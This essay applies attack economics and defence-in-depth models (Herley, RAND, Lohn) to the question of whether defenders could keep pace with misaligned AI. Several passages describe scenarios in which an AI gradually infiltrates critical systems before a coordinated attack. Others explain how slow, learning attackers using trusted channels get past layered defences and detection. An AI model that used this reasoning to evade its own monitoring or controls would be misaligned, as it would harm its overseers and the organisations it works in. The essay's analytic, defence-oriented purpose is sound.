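# State-sponsored intrusions and commodity cybercrime as separate arms races

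## Two kinds of attacker and the argument they test

Cyberattacks differ enormously in how much work the attacker puts into each victim. In phishing, the attacker poses as a bank or a colleague to get a password or a payment. The attacker can send the same message to millions of addresses without knowing who the recipients are, and can still profit if nearly all of them ignore it. By contrast, a team that spends a year planning an intrusion into one ministry or company studies the staff and the software, builds tools for that network alone, and tries again if the first way in fails.

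Automated filters stop most bulk phishing, but patient intrusions have severely breached organisations that had invested heavily in security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the victims. Some writers on AI risk cite the success of filters as a reason to expect that defenders will cope with dangerous AI, so it matters outside computer security whether the two kinds of attack are part of one contest or two separate ones.

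### Terms

A commodity attack, or bulk attack, goes to very many targets with little or no effort per target, usually for profit. A typical example is Emotet, malicious software (malware) that used the machines it infected to send more spam. It had infected 1.6 million systems by its takedown in January 2021, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). A targeted attack is aimed at a chosen victim and involves effort specific to that victim. According to *Command & Control* (Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja, 2014), an ordinary cybercriminal who meets a well-defended victim moves on to an easier one, while a targeted attacker stays with that victim.

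A state-sponsored intrusion is a break-in that a government carries out or pays for, usually for espionage or sabotage. Advanced persistent threat (APT) is the security industry's name for a well-resourced group that pursues chosen targets over months or years. Such groups are known for two methods, though criminals use both. One is exploiting zero-days, which are software flaws for which the maker has not yet issued a fix. The other is supply-chain compromise, in which the attacker reaches victims by tampering with software or services they already trust, as in the SolarWinds campaign.

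Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its detection. In 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, the median dwell time was 14 days across all cases and 122 days for espionage cases (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

An insider does harm through access that the victim legitimately gave. A misaligned AI has goals, and so takes actions, that differ from what its developers or users intended, which can happen without anyone involved wishing harm.

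### Four differences in one

Real attackers do not always fit the labels "criminal" and "state", because each label combines assumptions about what the attacker wants, how it picks victims, how much money and skill it has, and how long it will wait. The stereotypical criminal wants money, attacks anyone, has modest means and is in a hurry, while the stereotypical state attacker differs in all four respects.

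| Attacker | Motive | Choice of target | Resources | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of a spam network | Money | Anyone with an address | Moderate, and tiny per victim | Low |
| Activist who defaces a website | Publicity | One chosen organisation | Small | Low |
| Ransomware gang | Money | Often a network that another gang has already entered | Large | Low |
| North Korean operative in a remote IT job | Money for a state | Firms that hire remotely | Moderate | High |
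| Resentful employee | Grievance | The employer | Small, but with access | Varies |
| Espionage service | Secrets | One chosen organisation | Very large | High |

Only the top and bottom rows fit the usual picture. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's data and demand payment, can be skilled and well funded, but they seek quick results. North Korean operatives who take jobs under false identities want money, but Mandiant reported the same median dwell time for them as for spies, 122 days. North Korea's state-sponsored hackers also steal cryptocurrency from exchanges and individuals, as Google's *Cybercrime* describes.

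Sorting attackers by sponsor is also difficult in practice, because investigators often have to work out who the sponsor was. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* calls this "difficult, but not impossible", since attackers remove their traces and switch infrastructure. Sorting by skill produces different groups again, and *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019) puts some nation-states and some criminal organisations together in the middle class of a three-class scale.

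Resources and patience are the easiest pair to confuse, and a small model separates them. Allodi (2017), in *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, a paper written with Sandro Etalle, considers an attack on an industrial plant in two stages. The attacker first enters the office computers with bought tools, which the model assumes always works. The attacker may then explore the network until the machinery itself is within reach, and this succeeds with probability *p*. Let *V* be the value of the whole prize and α the share of it that the office break-in already yields. Going on is worthwhile only if

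*p* (1 − α) *V* e^(−δ*t*) > *C*

where *C* is the cost of the further work, *t* the time it takes, and δ the rate at which the prize loses value for the attacker through waiting. A well-resourced attacker can afford *C*, or has a lower *C* because the tools already exist. A patient attacker has a low δ.

Allodi's simulation uses *V* = 1000, *p* = 0.8, δ = 0.8 and *C* = 200. If α is 0.2, the further work is worthwhile only when it takes less than about 1.5 units of time. If δ falls to 0.1 and the costs stay the same, the limit rises to about 11.6 units. The numbers are illustrative (Allodi calls this a toy model), but in the model greater patience alone can make a target worth attacking.

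### RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) rather than two kinds. The study examines how AI companies could stop thieves from copying the files that hold a trained model. The researchers interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and built the scale in consultation with experts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions.

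| Level | Effort roughly comparable to, at most | Budget for the operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professionals; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority work |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; industrial spies; insiders |
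| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, and each level includes the capacities of those below it. The scale grades operations, so one group can appear at several levels. A campaign in which a skilled gang sends the same attack to everyone rates only OC1 or OC2. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations a year at OC4, but only a handful of operations reach OC5.

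RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates at OC3 because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though insiders have far less money and expertise. This grouping shows a limitation of using a single scale. The scale combines people, money, time and prior access into one number and leaves out motive, and an attacker with endless patience and a small budget has no natural place on it. An attacker's level also can't be inferred from the method of intrusion. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that attackers at every level could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems, so an intelligence service may well get in by a method that an amateur could have used.

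### The precedent argument and the objection to it

The argument from the record of filters runs as follows.

1. Spam filters, antivirus programs and similar defences kept pace with attackers by adapting whenever the attackers did.
2. Defenders who use AI could keep pace with dangerous AI in the same way.
3. Society can therefore learn from failures as they come, and does not have to get everything right in advance.

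The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of all three steps in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. For the first, they point to phishing, where mail scanning, browser warnings and operating-system protections improved over decades until they worked well against human attackers. For the second, they argue that AI lets defenders find flaws in their own systems before anyone exploits them. Google, for instance, has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. They expect the defences society builds against AI misuse to protect against misaligned AI too, because both kinds of defence sit outside the AI model, in the systems an attack would have to get through. For the third, they argue that organisations let a system make consequential decisions only after it has proved itself on lesser ones,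 so a badly behaved system fails early, when it can do little damage.

Kapoor and Narayanan return to the history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, once did billions of dollars of damage. Defenders responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who report flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Automated tools have been better than unaided humans at finding flaws for years. Anyone could use them for free, including attackers, and they became core tools of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had a complete advantage for a time and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. They argue for heavy investment in defence and do not expect it to happen by itself.

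The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) takes the method further. It proposes "defensive AI" that learns what normal activity looks like and also trains on attack patterns, from phishing emails and card fraud to malicious DNA designs. Training examples are plentiful for phishing and card fraud but not for malicious DNA designs.

That gap leads to the objection that the precedent comes from the easier contest. Spam filters have succeeded against attackers who send the same message to everyone and give up when it stops making money. Defenses have failed against attackers who choose a victim and persist, as in SolarWinds and Stuxnet, the sabotage of an Iranian nuclear facility. If a misaligned AI would behave more like these persistent attackers, the success of spam filters is weak evidence about how well defenses would work against it. Narayanan and Kapoor's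 own example is a targeted attack, a phishing email written for one employee of a large company, but it does not settle the matter because they give no separate success rates for personal and bulk messages.

Writers who worry about AI takeover describe the persistent kind of attacker. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* describes one scenario in which an AI gradually infiltrates important systems and then launches a coordinated attack, and another in which it attacks fast, before deployment. It adds that defensive AI must obey legal constraints that its opponent can ignore. The third step of the argument is vulnerable here, since nobody learns from a failure that leaves no one able to respond. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* treats this danger as partly avoidable, because no single AI system could take over if the rest of the world stayed strong enough relative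 to each one. But that is close to what the second step was supposed to establish.

The objection assumes that the two contests differ in a way that changes who wins, and that a misaligned AI resembles the patient intruder more than the spammer. A reader could accept the first assumption and reject the second.

### What would make it two arms races

An arms race is a contest in which each side keeps adapting to the other, whether or not either is winning. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, apply the term to the magazine *Clarkesworld*, which reopened to submissions once it believed it could tell human stories from machine-written ones, with no way of knowing how long that would last. Phishing shows the same pattern. Email phishing fell to 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, which Kutscher attributes to better automated controls,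 and voice phishing rose to 11% as attackers turned to the telephone.

Two such races would be distinct if they differed in three respects, one of which is the constraint on the attacker. The maker of a bulk attack tool has to watch the whole population of possible victims and, as Allodi explains, has reason to update the tool only when its overall success rate is too low to be commercially viable. The same attacks therefore circulate for almost two years before new ones replace them at scale. That overall rate doesn't matter to someone attacking a single network. Herley's cost model, from the economics of cybercrime, makes the bulk attacker's constraint precise.

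The two kinds of attacker also differ in how much feedback reaches the defender. A bulk attack delivers thousands of near-identical samples to the people who build filters, while a tool made for one victim may turn up only once. Gardiner and colleagues point out that this rarity hurts defenders in several ways, because some security products treat repeated sightings of a file as a sign of malice, and security companies may give priority to the most widespread threats.

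If defenders did about equally well against both kinds of attack, differences in constraint and feedback would matter little for the precedent. Worse results against targeted attacks would not be enough to prove that there are two separate races, since a single race with stronger opponents at one end would also produce them, and RAND's continuum fits that picture. The boundary between the two kinds of attacker may also move. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* warns that AI can turn rare expertise into a commodity, which would let ordinary criminals carry out attacks that once took a specialist team.

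The evidence comes from formal models, tests of filters, breach statistics, case reports and trials of AI systems, and each is limited in a different way. Formal models show only what follows from their assumptions. Filter tests measure performance on attacks that have already been labelled. Breach statistics leave out unnoticed intrusions, and the most patient attackers are the most likely to be missing. Case reports over-represent dramatic successes relative to quiet failures, and AI trials run under conditions the experimenters chose. We therefore can't infer a filter's catch rate on spies from its catch rate on spam, or the number of similar attempts that failed from one famous breach.

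## The economics of bulk and targeted attacks

Close to two billion people used the internet in 2010. Many of them neglected basic security, yet only a small fraction became victims in a given year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper presented that year by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, explains this by the attackers' costs. An attacker who wants money can't afford to attack most people in most of the ways that would work. Herley developed the idea in papers from 2012 and 2014 and in work with his colleague Dinei Florêncio. The papers are about financial crime, but one can also infer from them which constraints a government's hackers would escape.

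### The textbook model and its limits

The textbook model of security has one defender and one attacker, whom Herley calls Alice and Mallory in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014). Mallory has a list of possible attacks and works through it until one succeeds or the list runs out. In this model, Alice is safe only if she blocks every attack on the list, and a defence that leaves one open is worth no more than no defence at all.

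The logic is sound for one attacker and one user, but it can't describe everyone online. Even if there were two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most users can't each have their own attacker. If the model held for everyone, everyone who skipped a precaution would be harmed, but most people skip most precautions and not all of them are harmed.

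In place of Mallory's unlimited determination, Herley puts a condition on money, the profit constraint:

E{*G*} − *C* > 0

Here E{*G*} is the attacker's average gain per attack and *C* is the average cost. The average includes failed attacks, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash. The constraint vanishes only if the gain is infinite or the cost is zero. Spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic if cybercrime had zero cost, as people often assume it does.

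### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Some attacks meet the profit constraint by costing almost nothing per person. If *C*(*N*) is the total cost of attacking *N* people, an attack is scalable when

*C*(2*N*) ≪ 2*C*(*N*)

If an attacker pays a fixed sum *F* for tools and servers and a sum *c* for each of *N* targets, the total is *F* + *cN*. Doubling the number of targets raises it to *F* + 2*cN*, a very small increase when *cN* is tiny compared with *F*. This is the case for phishing sent as spam, viruses and worms that spread indiscriminately, and web pages that infect visitors through browser flaws.

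An attack that needs even an hour of work on each target doesn't scale. This rules out phishing emails written for one recipient, guessing a password from the name of the victim's dog, and any attack that requires standing near the victim's screen. Herley counts only a minority of attack types as scalable, although they are the ones that everybody sees. This visibility hurts the attackers, since an attack on millions of people alerts defenders and attracts imitators who compete for the same victims.

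Bulk attacks reach far more people than targeted attacks for the same money. Herley's 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker* uses the example of a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For that money, an attacker who spent an hour at the minimum wage on each victim would reach 386 people, about one for every 900,000 emails in the spam campaign.

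In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of recipients fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a tailored one. That 4.5-fold improvement is small against a 900,000-fold gap in reach. In the spam campaign, it would justify spending only a few thousandths of a cent more per message, so tailoring would pay only if it were fully automated. AI may lower costs like these. In *Failure got cheap*, lucavauda reports an argument by Carlini and colleagues that cheaper exploits would make niche software worth attacking.

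An attacker who works on victims one at a time has to find people worth far more than the average, which is possible only if value is concentrated in a few people and visible from outside. Most people are not worth attacking individually. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) quotes Herley as telling a conference that "Most users never see most attacks."

### Finding a target worth attacking

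In Herley's terms, a target is viable if an attack on it would succeed and yield more than it costs. Wealth alone doesn't make someone viable, because knowing who the richest people in the world are doesn't make it easy to extract money from them. Attackers can't observe viability directly, so they have to guess from signs such as a person's employer, occupation or address.

Let *d* be the fraction of the population that is viable. Let *L* be the number of times commoner a sign is among viable targets than among the rest. Bayes' theorem gives the probability *P* that a person who shows the sign is viable. It is simplest to write in odds:

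*P* / (1 − *P*) = *L* × *d* / (1 − *d*)

Now suppose the attacker goes broke unless at least a fraction *T* of attacks succeed. *P* must then be at least *T*, so the sign must satisfy

*L* ≥ [*T* / (1 − *T*)] × [(1 − *d*) / *d*]

which is close to *T*/*d* when *T* and *d* are both small. If one attack in 20 has to succeed and one person in 10,000 is viable, *T*/*d* is 500, and the exact figure is 526. The attacker needs a sign about 500 times commoner among viable targets than among everyone else.

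Signs that good are rare. Herley compares the problem to medical screening, where, after decades of research on millions of cases, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. If one person in 10,000 were viable, an attacker using a sign as good as a mammogram would succeed in only about one attack in 690.

The same sign also becomes much less useful as viable targets become rarer. One that gives 90% certainty when *d* is 0.01 gives only about 0.9% when *d* is 0.00001, so fewer than one attack in 100 would succeed. Herley gives the second figure as 0.09%, as does the version in *Communications of the ACM*, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, but this is a mistake. It comes from applying the approximation *P* ≈ *L* × *d* to the 90% case, although the approximation holds only when *P* is far below 1. This makes *L* equal to 90, while the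 exact formula makes it 891.

Attacking everyone avoids having to search for viable targets, but it isn't always profitable. Herley's 2012 paper *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* shows that it is profitable only if *d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*), where *d* is the fraction of people who are viable targets, *G* is the net gain from a viable target and *C* is the cost of an attempt. If 1% of people are viable, the net gain from each success has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. Spam meets this condition because *C* is close to zero.

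Attackers who have to choose their targets leave most viable ones alone. Herley models this by having the attacker score each person, and assumes that the scores follow bell curves, with a higher average for viable people. Suppose that a success brings in 100 times the cost of an attempt and that one person in 100,000 is viable. A country of 200 million then has 2,000 viable targets. An attacker who scores a viable person above a non-viable one 95% of the time makes the most profit by attacking about 70 of them (3.5%). At 99% the number rises to about 640, and at 90% it falls to about four. The attacker leaves the rest alone, however weak their defences, because reaching them would mean wasting too much effort on people who yield nothing.

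These figures depend on the assumed curves, and nobody has measured the real ones. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A better score would help the attacker much more, but building one takes many examples of past victims, which are scarce when victims are rare. Variety in people's weaknesses also protects the population. In one of Herley's examples, dividing the same number of vulnerable people among 20 different weaknesses reduces the number of victims 17-fold. Competition makes attacks less profitable still. *Small World*, a 2013 paper, shows that several attackers targeting the same population extract less in total than one would alone.

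Herley uses the Nigerian scam to illustrate the cost of false positives, people who take up the attacker's time and then pay nothing. The first email, which offers a share of a fortune, costs almost nothing to send, but corresponding with those who reply takes weeks. In a catalogue of such emails, 51% name Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% name a different West African country, even though many people now associate Nigeria with this fraud. Herley argues that an absurd story drives away people who would see through it halfway and leaves the scammer with the most gullible, so a more plausible letter would attract more replies but make less money. This fits the counts well, but he has no experiment comparing the profits from plausible and implausible letters, so habit or copying could also partly explain why scammers name Nigeria.

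### The average user and the weakest link

Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that an attacker who targets a whole population faces the sum of everyone's defensive efforts, because the total takings have to cover the cost of attacking all the targets. A determined attacker with a single victim instead faces that victim's weakest link.

Some people use their dog's name as a bank password, and a thief who knew it could empty the account. Finding out the name and trying it may well work against one chosen person. Doing the same to a million users would lose money, even though it would work on many of them, because finding out all their dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth.

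Careless users therefore benefit from careful ones. If enough people protect themselves to make an attack unprofitable, the attacker drops it and the unprotected escape too. In *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)*, the security writer Bruce Schneier gives a simpler account of how one user's security depends on others'. He calls security "relative" because criminals who want any thousand credit card numbers will go after whoever is less secure, so it is enough to be better protected than other people. Schneier expects criminals to pick out the worst-protected, while in Herley's model these users often escape because the attacker can't find them cheaply enough.

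Neither protection helps an organisation much once an attacker has singled it out. Suppose 10,000 people are equally likely to open a malicious attachment. If they are strangers to each other, a criminal needs enough of them to open it to cover the cost of the campaign. But if they all work for one ministry, a spy may need only one to open it, however cautious the other 9,999 are. How much layered defences help depends on whether the layers fail together.

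### Turning access into money

Even a successful break-in may earn a criminal nothing. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, show this with stolen bank passwords and Regulation E, a US rule that limits a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50. If anyone with a password could move money irreversibly and without a trace, customers could send their savings to themselves, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not guarantee refunds if this were easy, so they must be able to reverse most transfers that require only a password.

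Thieves get around the problem with money mules, who often believe they have taken a real job handling payments. In the paper's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 to the thief by a service whose payments can't be reversed. When the fraud is discovered, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, so the mule loses the $8,100 that the thief gained.

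Most mules are useless after one transfer, so a thief needs a steady supply of them. In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley call their recruitment "the true bottleneck" in online fraud. They cite an estimate by Cisco, the network equipment company, that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. Sellers on criminal markets have also offered account details with a face value of $10 million for $500, which would make no sense if emptying the accounts were easy. These are only asking prices from anonymous sellers, so they are weaker evidence than they seem, and Florêncio and Herley say they know of no published account of anyone observing such a sale.

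Other kinds of access were no more lucrative when Herley wrote. According to a study Herley cites, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

The argument about passwords covers only US consumers. In *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, jabenninghoff (2012) reports the journalist Brian Krebs's objection that the main victims of credential theft are small and medium-sized businesses. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts that Krebs documented from businesses and charities, which came to about $5 million. Banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of that, which supports the claim that stolen money is hard to keep, but four of the five victims still lost a combined total of about $1 million.

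Ransomware has made this part of the account more outdated than any other. Herley mentioned it in 2014 as one possible strategy, which worked best against people without good backups. Victims who pay in cryptocurrency make the irreversible transfer themselves, so the gang doesn't need a mule to get the money. The gang still has to make a profit, but a ransom from one large organisation can pay for a lot of work on attacking it, so criminals too can afford to choose their victims.

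### When the attacker is a state

An intelligence service that wants one ministry's files escapes most of these constraints. It is after information rather than money, so it has nothing to launder. Herley notes that in many non-financial attacks, the attacker has succeeded once they gain access. A bank can't reverse the copying of a file. The service still has to find, translate and read the right documents, but the victim can do little to hinder that.

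The service also knows its target in advance. It doesn't have to search a population for someone viable, so *d* and *T* no longer apply, and the target lacks the protection that rarity gives everybody else. The service still has to find the employee or machine with the right access inside the ministry, but it searches among thousands of candidates rather than hundreds of millions.

Finally, the service doesn't recover its budget from its victims. This matters most when success is rare. Herley considers a criminal who pays $20 per attack, succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average and starts with $10,000. The money covers 500 attempts, so the criminal has about a 60% chance of running out before the first success, even if one success would repay the cost of 1,000 attempts. The criminal also can't tell whether the failures come from bad luck or a bad plan. A government can keep funding attacks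 through a long run of failures, and it can accept an operation that never pays for itself.

Without these constraints, the attacker looks much like the textbook Mallory. Schneier reaches the same conclusion from practice. He argues that against an attacker who wants you in particular, the absolute level of your security matters, and being better protected than your peers doesn't help. This conclusion doesn't depend on the attacker being exceptionally skilled. *Types of Attack* (2012) puts an attacker's skill and the degree of targeting on separate axes, and the economics concerns only the targeting.

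Herley doesn't draw this conclusion about states. He limits his claims to financially motivated attacks and leaves open, as a question for research, which targets are most at risk from attacks with other motives. He calls the textbook model appropriate in "high-assurance settings" but doesn't test it there. His papers give good reasons to think that attackers' need to make a profit protects most people from most attacks. They contain no evidence about how often attackers succeed when they don't need a profit, and an attacker with the resources to keep trying may still fail.

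States also have budgets, priorities and a limited number of skilled people. A team that spends a year on one ministry can't spend that year on another. RAND estimates that only a handful of operations reach its highest level, which implies that even the leading cyber powers have to choose between targets.

State services face a choice similar to the criminal's. Suppose that access to a target is worth *V* to the service, in whatever terms it ranks its priorities, and that an operation succeeds with probability *p* and requires resources *c*, in money and staff time. A service with a fixed budget does roughly best by ranking its targets by *pV*/*c* and working down the list until the budget runs out. A defender who doubles *c* halves that target's score and may push it below the cutoff. Because the service does not need to make a profit, the cutoff depends on the other targets on the list.

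The little evidence available suggests that targeted attackers do try to save effort. Securosis' *the new path of least resistance* describes how attackers broke into RSA, a company that makes login tokens, to get at the US defence contractors who used them. The contractors were so well defended that a direct attack was in many cases not worth the effort, so the attackers looked for an easier route to the same targets, whereas an ordinary criminal would have looked for other victims.

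*Managing the targeted cyber threat* (2008) also puts a limit on persistence, since an attack on particular information is worthwhile only while it costs less than the information is worth. A defender can at least try to estimate that limit for a file with a market price, but for a state secret it depends on what another government would give to know it. Writing about the Sony breach in *Entries Tagged "advanced persistent threats"*, Schneier holds that a sufficiently skilled, funded and motivated attacker will get into any network, but also that good security makes many kinds of attack harder, costlier and riskier.

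Better defence could therefore reduce the number of targets that an intelligence service has the resources to attack without making its most important targets safe. The effect depends largely on whether another target would serve the attacker as well. North Korean hackers who want cryptocurrency can turn to a different exchange if the first is too well protected, but a service that wants one ministry's negotiating position has to break into the systems of that ministry or of someone with whom it has shared the position.

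## Models of attackers who persist and learn

An intelligence service that needs one ministry's files can try again after a failed break-in. Its chance of succeeding on the second attempt depends on how much that attempt differs from the first. A mail filter that stops one copy of an infected attachment will also stop later copies, but an attacker who studies why each attachment failed may eventually get a different one through.

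*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) puts this difference into formulas. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asks what would happen if AI supplied attackers who were both numerous and original. Worms and botnets are already numerous, but their copies all try the same thing.

### Identical, independent and learning attempts

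Lohn considers defence in depth, where an attacker has to get past several layers, such as a password, a firewall and a program that looks for unusual activity. The probability *L* that at least one attempt gets past all of them is

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*

Suppose an attacker makes *N* attempts against *n* layers, each of which fails to stop an attempt with probability *p*. A single attempt gets through with probability *p*^*n*, so all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*.

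The formula reconciles two common claims about who has the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews nine arguments that defence has the advantage and nine that offence does. One argument for defence is that attackers must penetrate every layer, and one for offence is that they need to succeed only once. Both are true, and the formula represents the first with *n* and the second with *N*.

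In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers each fail 43% of the time. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.0002, or about once in 4,600 tries. Making the identical attempt a thousand times doesn't raise that probability, because the attempts all succeed or all fail. If the thousand attempts differ enough that one failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.19.

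The defender can offset that increase with fairly few extra layers. When *L* and *p*^*n* are both small, the formula simplifies to *N* ≈ *L*/*p*^*n*, so each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts the attacker needs by 1/*p*, which is 2.3 in this example. About eight more layers therefore offset each thousandfold increase in attempts. Lohn's main conclusion is that small gains in the number or quality of defences can compensate for exponential growth in independent attacks.

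The same exponent also helps the attacker. If better methods raise *p* from 0.43 to 0.6, a single attempt becomes 28 times more likely to succeed, and a thousand independent attempts will almost certainly include a success. Lohn acknowledges this and expects that AI could move *p* either way, by helping defenders investigate more alerts or by inventing better tactics for attackers. The conclusion about exponential growth therefore applies to the number of attackers, not their skill.

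It also changes if attackers learn. Suppose an attacker who has broken a layer can get past it every time from then on. The average number of failures before breaking one layer is (1 − *p*)/*p*, so the average for all of them is

*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*

With ten layers and *p* = 0.43, the learning attacker fails about 13 times, compared with thousands of times for an attacker who starts afresh on each attempt. Adding seven layers causes the learning attacker only about nine more failures. Layers alone no longer give the defender an exponential advantage, so the defender has to catch the attacker during those failures.

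### Catching an attacker who learns

Lohn therefore gives the defender a probability *d* of detecting each attempt. Detection ends the campaign, and the defender then repairs every broken layer. If *N_A* attackers each run one campaign, the probability that at least one of them gets through undetected is

*L* = 1 − (1 − (1 − *d*)^(*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*))^*N_A*

When *p* and *d* are small and there are many attackers, the defences are viable only if

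*nd*/*p* − ln(*N_A*) > 1

The term *nd*/*p* is roughly the number of times the defender would expect to detect an attacker who kept going until every layer was broken. The number of attackers enters only through its natural logarithm, so multiplying it by ten adds only 2.3 to what the defender must offset. Lohn says the left side should exceed 1 by "more than a few" for the risk to be acceptable in practice.

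His example has 15 layers, each of which takes an average of 20 attempts to break (*p* = 0.05), a defender who detects 5% of attempts, and 100,000 attackers. The left side is 15 − 11.5 = 3.5, and the formula gives a breach probability of just under 5%. According to Lohn, doubling any one of the number of layers, the attempts per layer or the detection rate would reduce it to about one in 100 million.

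These figures are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts. Some attackers are lucky and break several layers quickly, before the defender has had many chances to see them, and they account for most of the breaches. The probability that an attacker breaks a given layer before being detected is

*q* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

and the probability of breaking all of them undetected is *q*^*n*. In Lohn's example, an attempt is as likely to be detected as to break the layer, so *q* is close to a coin toss, at 0.51. Winning 15 such tosses in a row is a one in 22,000 event, and among 100,000 attackers about four would manage it. The breach probability is then about 99%, and the defender needs 22 layers to bring it below 5%.

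Lohn's qualitative conclusion still holds after this correction. Each layer still roughly halves an attacker's chances, so three or four more layers offset a tenfold increase in attackers. But the ways of improving a defence are no longer interchangeable. Doubling the layers to 30 reduces the breach probability to about 0.0002, while doubling the detection rate reduces it only to about 0.01.

Lohn also models delay in time rather than attempts. If the defender detects an intruder at rate λ and the intruder needs time τ to break each layer, the probability of breaking all *n* layers undetected is e^(−λτ*n*). When λτ is 1, about 21 layers keep the risk that any of a million independent attacks succeeds at one in a thousand, and about 35 do so for a trillion. If attackers become ten times faster and defenders don't, keeping the same risk for a million attacks takes more than 200 layers. Relative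 speed matters far more in this model than the number of attacks.

If both sides speed up equally, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can fit more attacks into a year. Lohn doubts that AI will speed up every part of an attack. People still take time to fall for a phishing message, and network bandwidth limits how fast files can be copied. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

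### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas treat the layers as independent, but real layers often have weaknesses in common. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, an earlier paper that derives the basic formula, adds a factor *f* for this:

*L* = 1 − (1 − *f*^(*n* − 1) *p*^*n*)^*N*

If *f* is 1, the layers are independent. If *f* is above 1, an attempt that has passed one layer is more likely to pass the next, which could happen if two security products relied on the same list of known malware. In the example with ten layers, an *f* of 1.2 would raise the chance of passing each layer after the first from 43% to 52%. The probability that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds would then rise from 19% to 67%.

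Attackers who compromise a trusted channel can bypass several layers of defence at once. The SolarWinds attackers did this through a software update, which a firewall, a malware scanner and the staff may all accept because it comes from a trusted supplier. Adding another layer that accepts the same update does not stop such an attack.

Detection is the other weak point. Lohn observes that attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts. An attacker who obtains a copy of the victim's security software can also test attacks against it without the victim seeing the failures. The table applies the corrected formula to Lohn's 15 layers, first with his numbers and then with a channel that bypasses ten layers, a tenfold fall in detection, or both.

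| Case | Chance that one attacker gets through undetected | Attackers needed for an even chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Lohn's numbers | 1 in 22,000 | About 16,000 |
| Trusted channel bypasses ten layers | 1 in 28 | 20 |
| Detection falls from 5% to 0.5% per attempt | 1 in 4 | 3 |
| Both | Nearly 2 in 3 | 1 |

A defence that could withstand thousands of ordinary attackers may fail against a few quiet ones. With detection at 0.5%, the defender would need about 160 layers to keep the risk from 100,000 attackers below 5%. No organisation could run that many, and Lohn points out that each added layer tends to annoy users, slow work or cost money.

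Lohn's result depends just as much on his assumption that the defender can tell from logs which layers the attacker broke and then fixes them all. An attacker who returns must then start from the beginning and, with Lohn's numbers, would need about 22,000 campaigns on average to succeed. If the defender throws the attacker out but repairs nothing, the same attacker gets through after being caught about 14 times.

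Attackers who pool what they learn would weaken the defence in a similar way. Lohn leaves this out, reasoning that attackers would worry that defenders might listen in and fix the broken layers. That is plausible for rival criminals, but a single service that runs many campaigns can share its results internally.

Lohn's 2019 paper also covers a defender who fixes layers one at a time while attackers go on breaking others. The number of layers required is then greater than

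*N* × (time to find and fix a layer) / (time to break one)

where *N* is now the number of attackers. If breaking a layer takes a week and finding and fixing it takes ten, the defender needs more than ten layers against one attacker and more than a thousand against a hundred. The exponential advantage has disappeared again, and Lohn calls this game of "whack-a-mole" untenable for organisations with many attackers. The optimistic result thus depends on detection leading to a complete clean-up.

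The 2026 model omits some effects that favour the defender. Patching a flaw after one attack also stops everyone else who had found it. Attackers also resemble one another. In a 2019 paper, Lohn points out that hackers form tight communities, and finds that similarity among attackers helps the defender more than similarity among layers of defence hurts. The same might apply to many copies of one AI.

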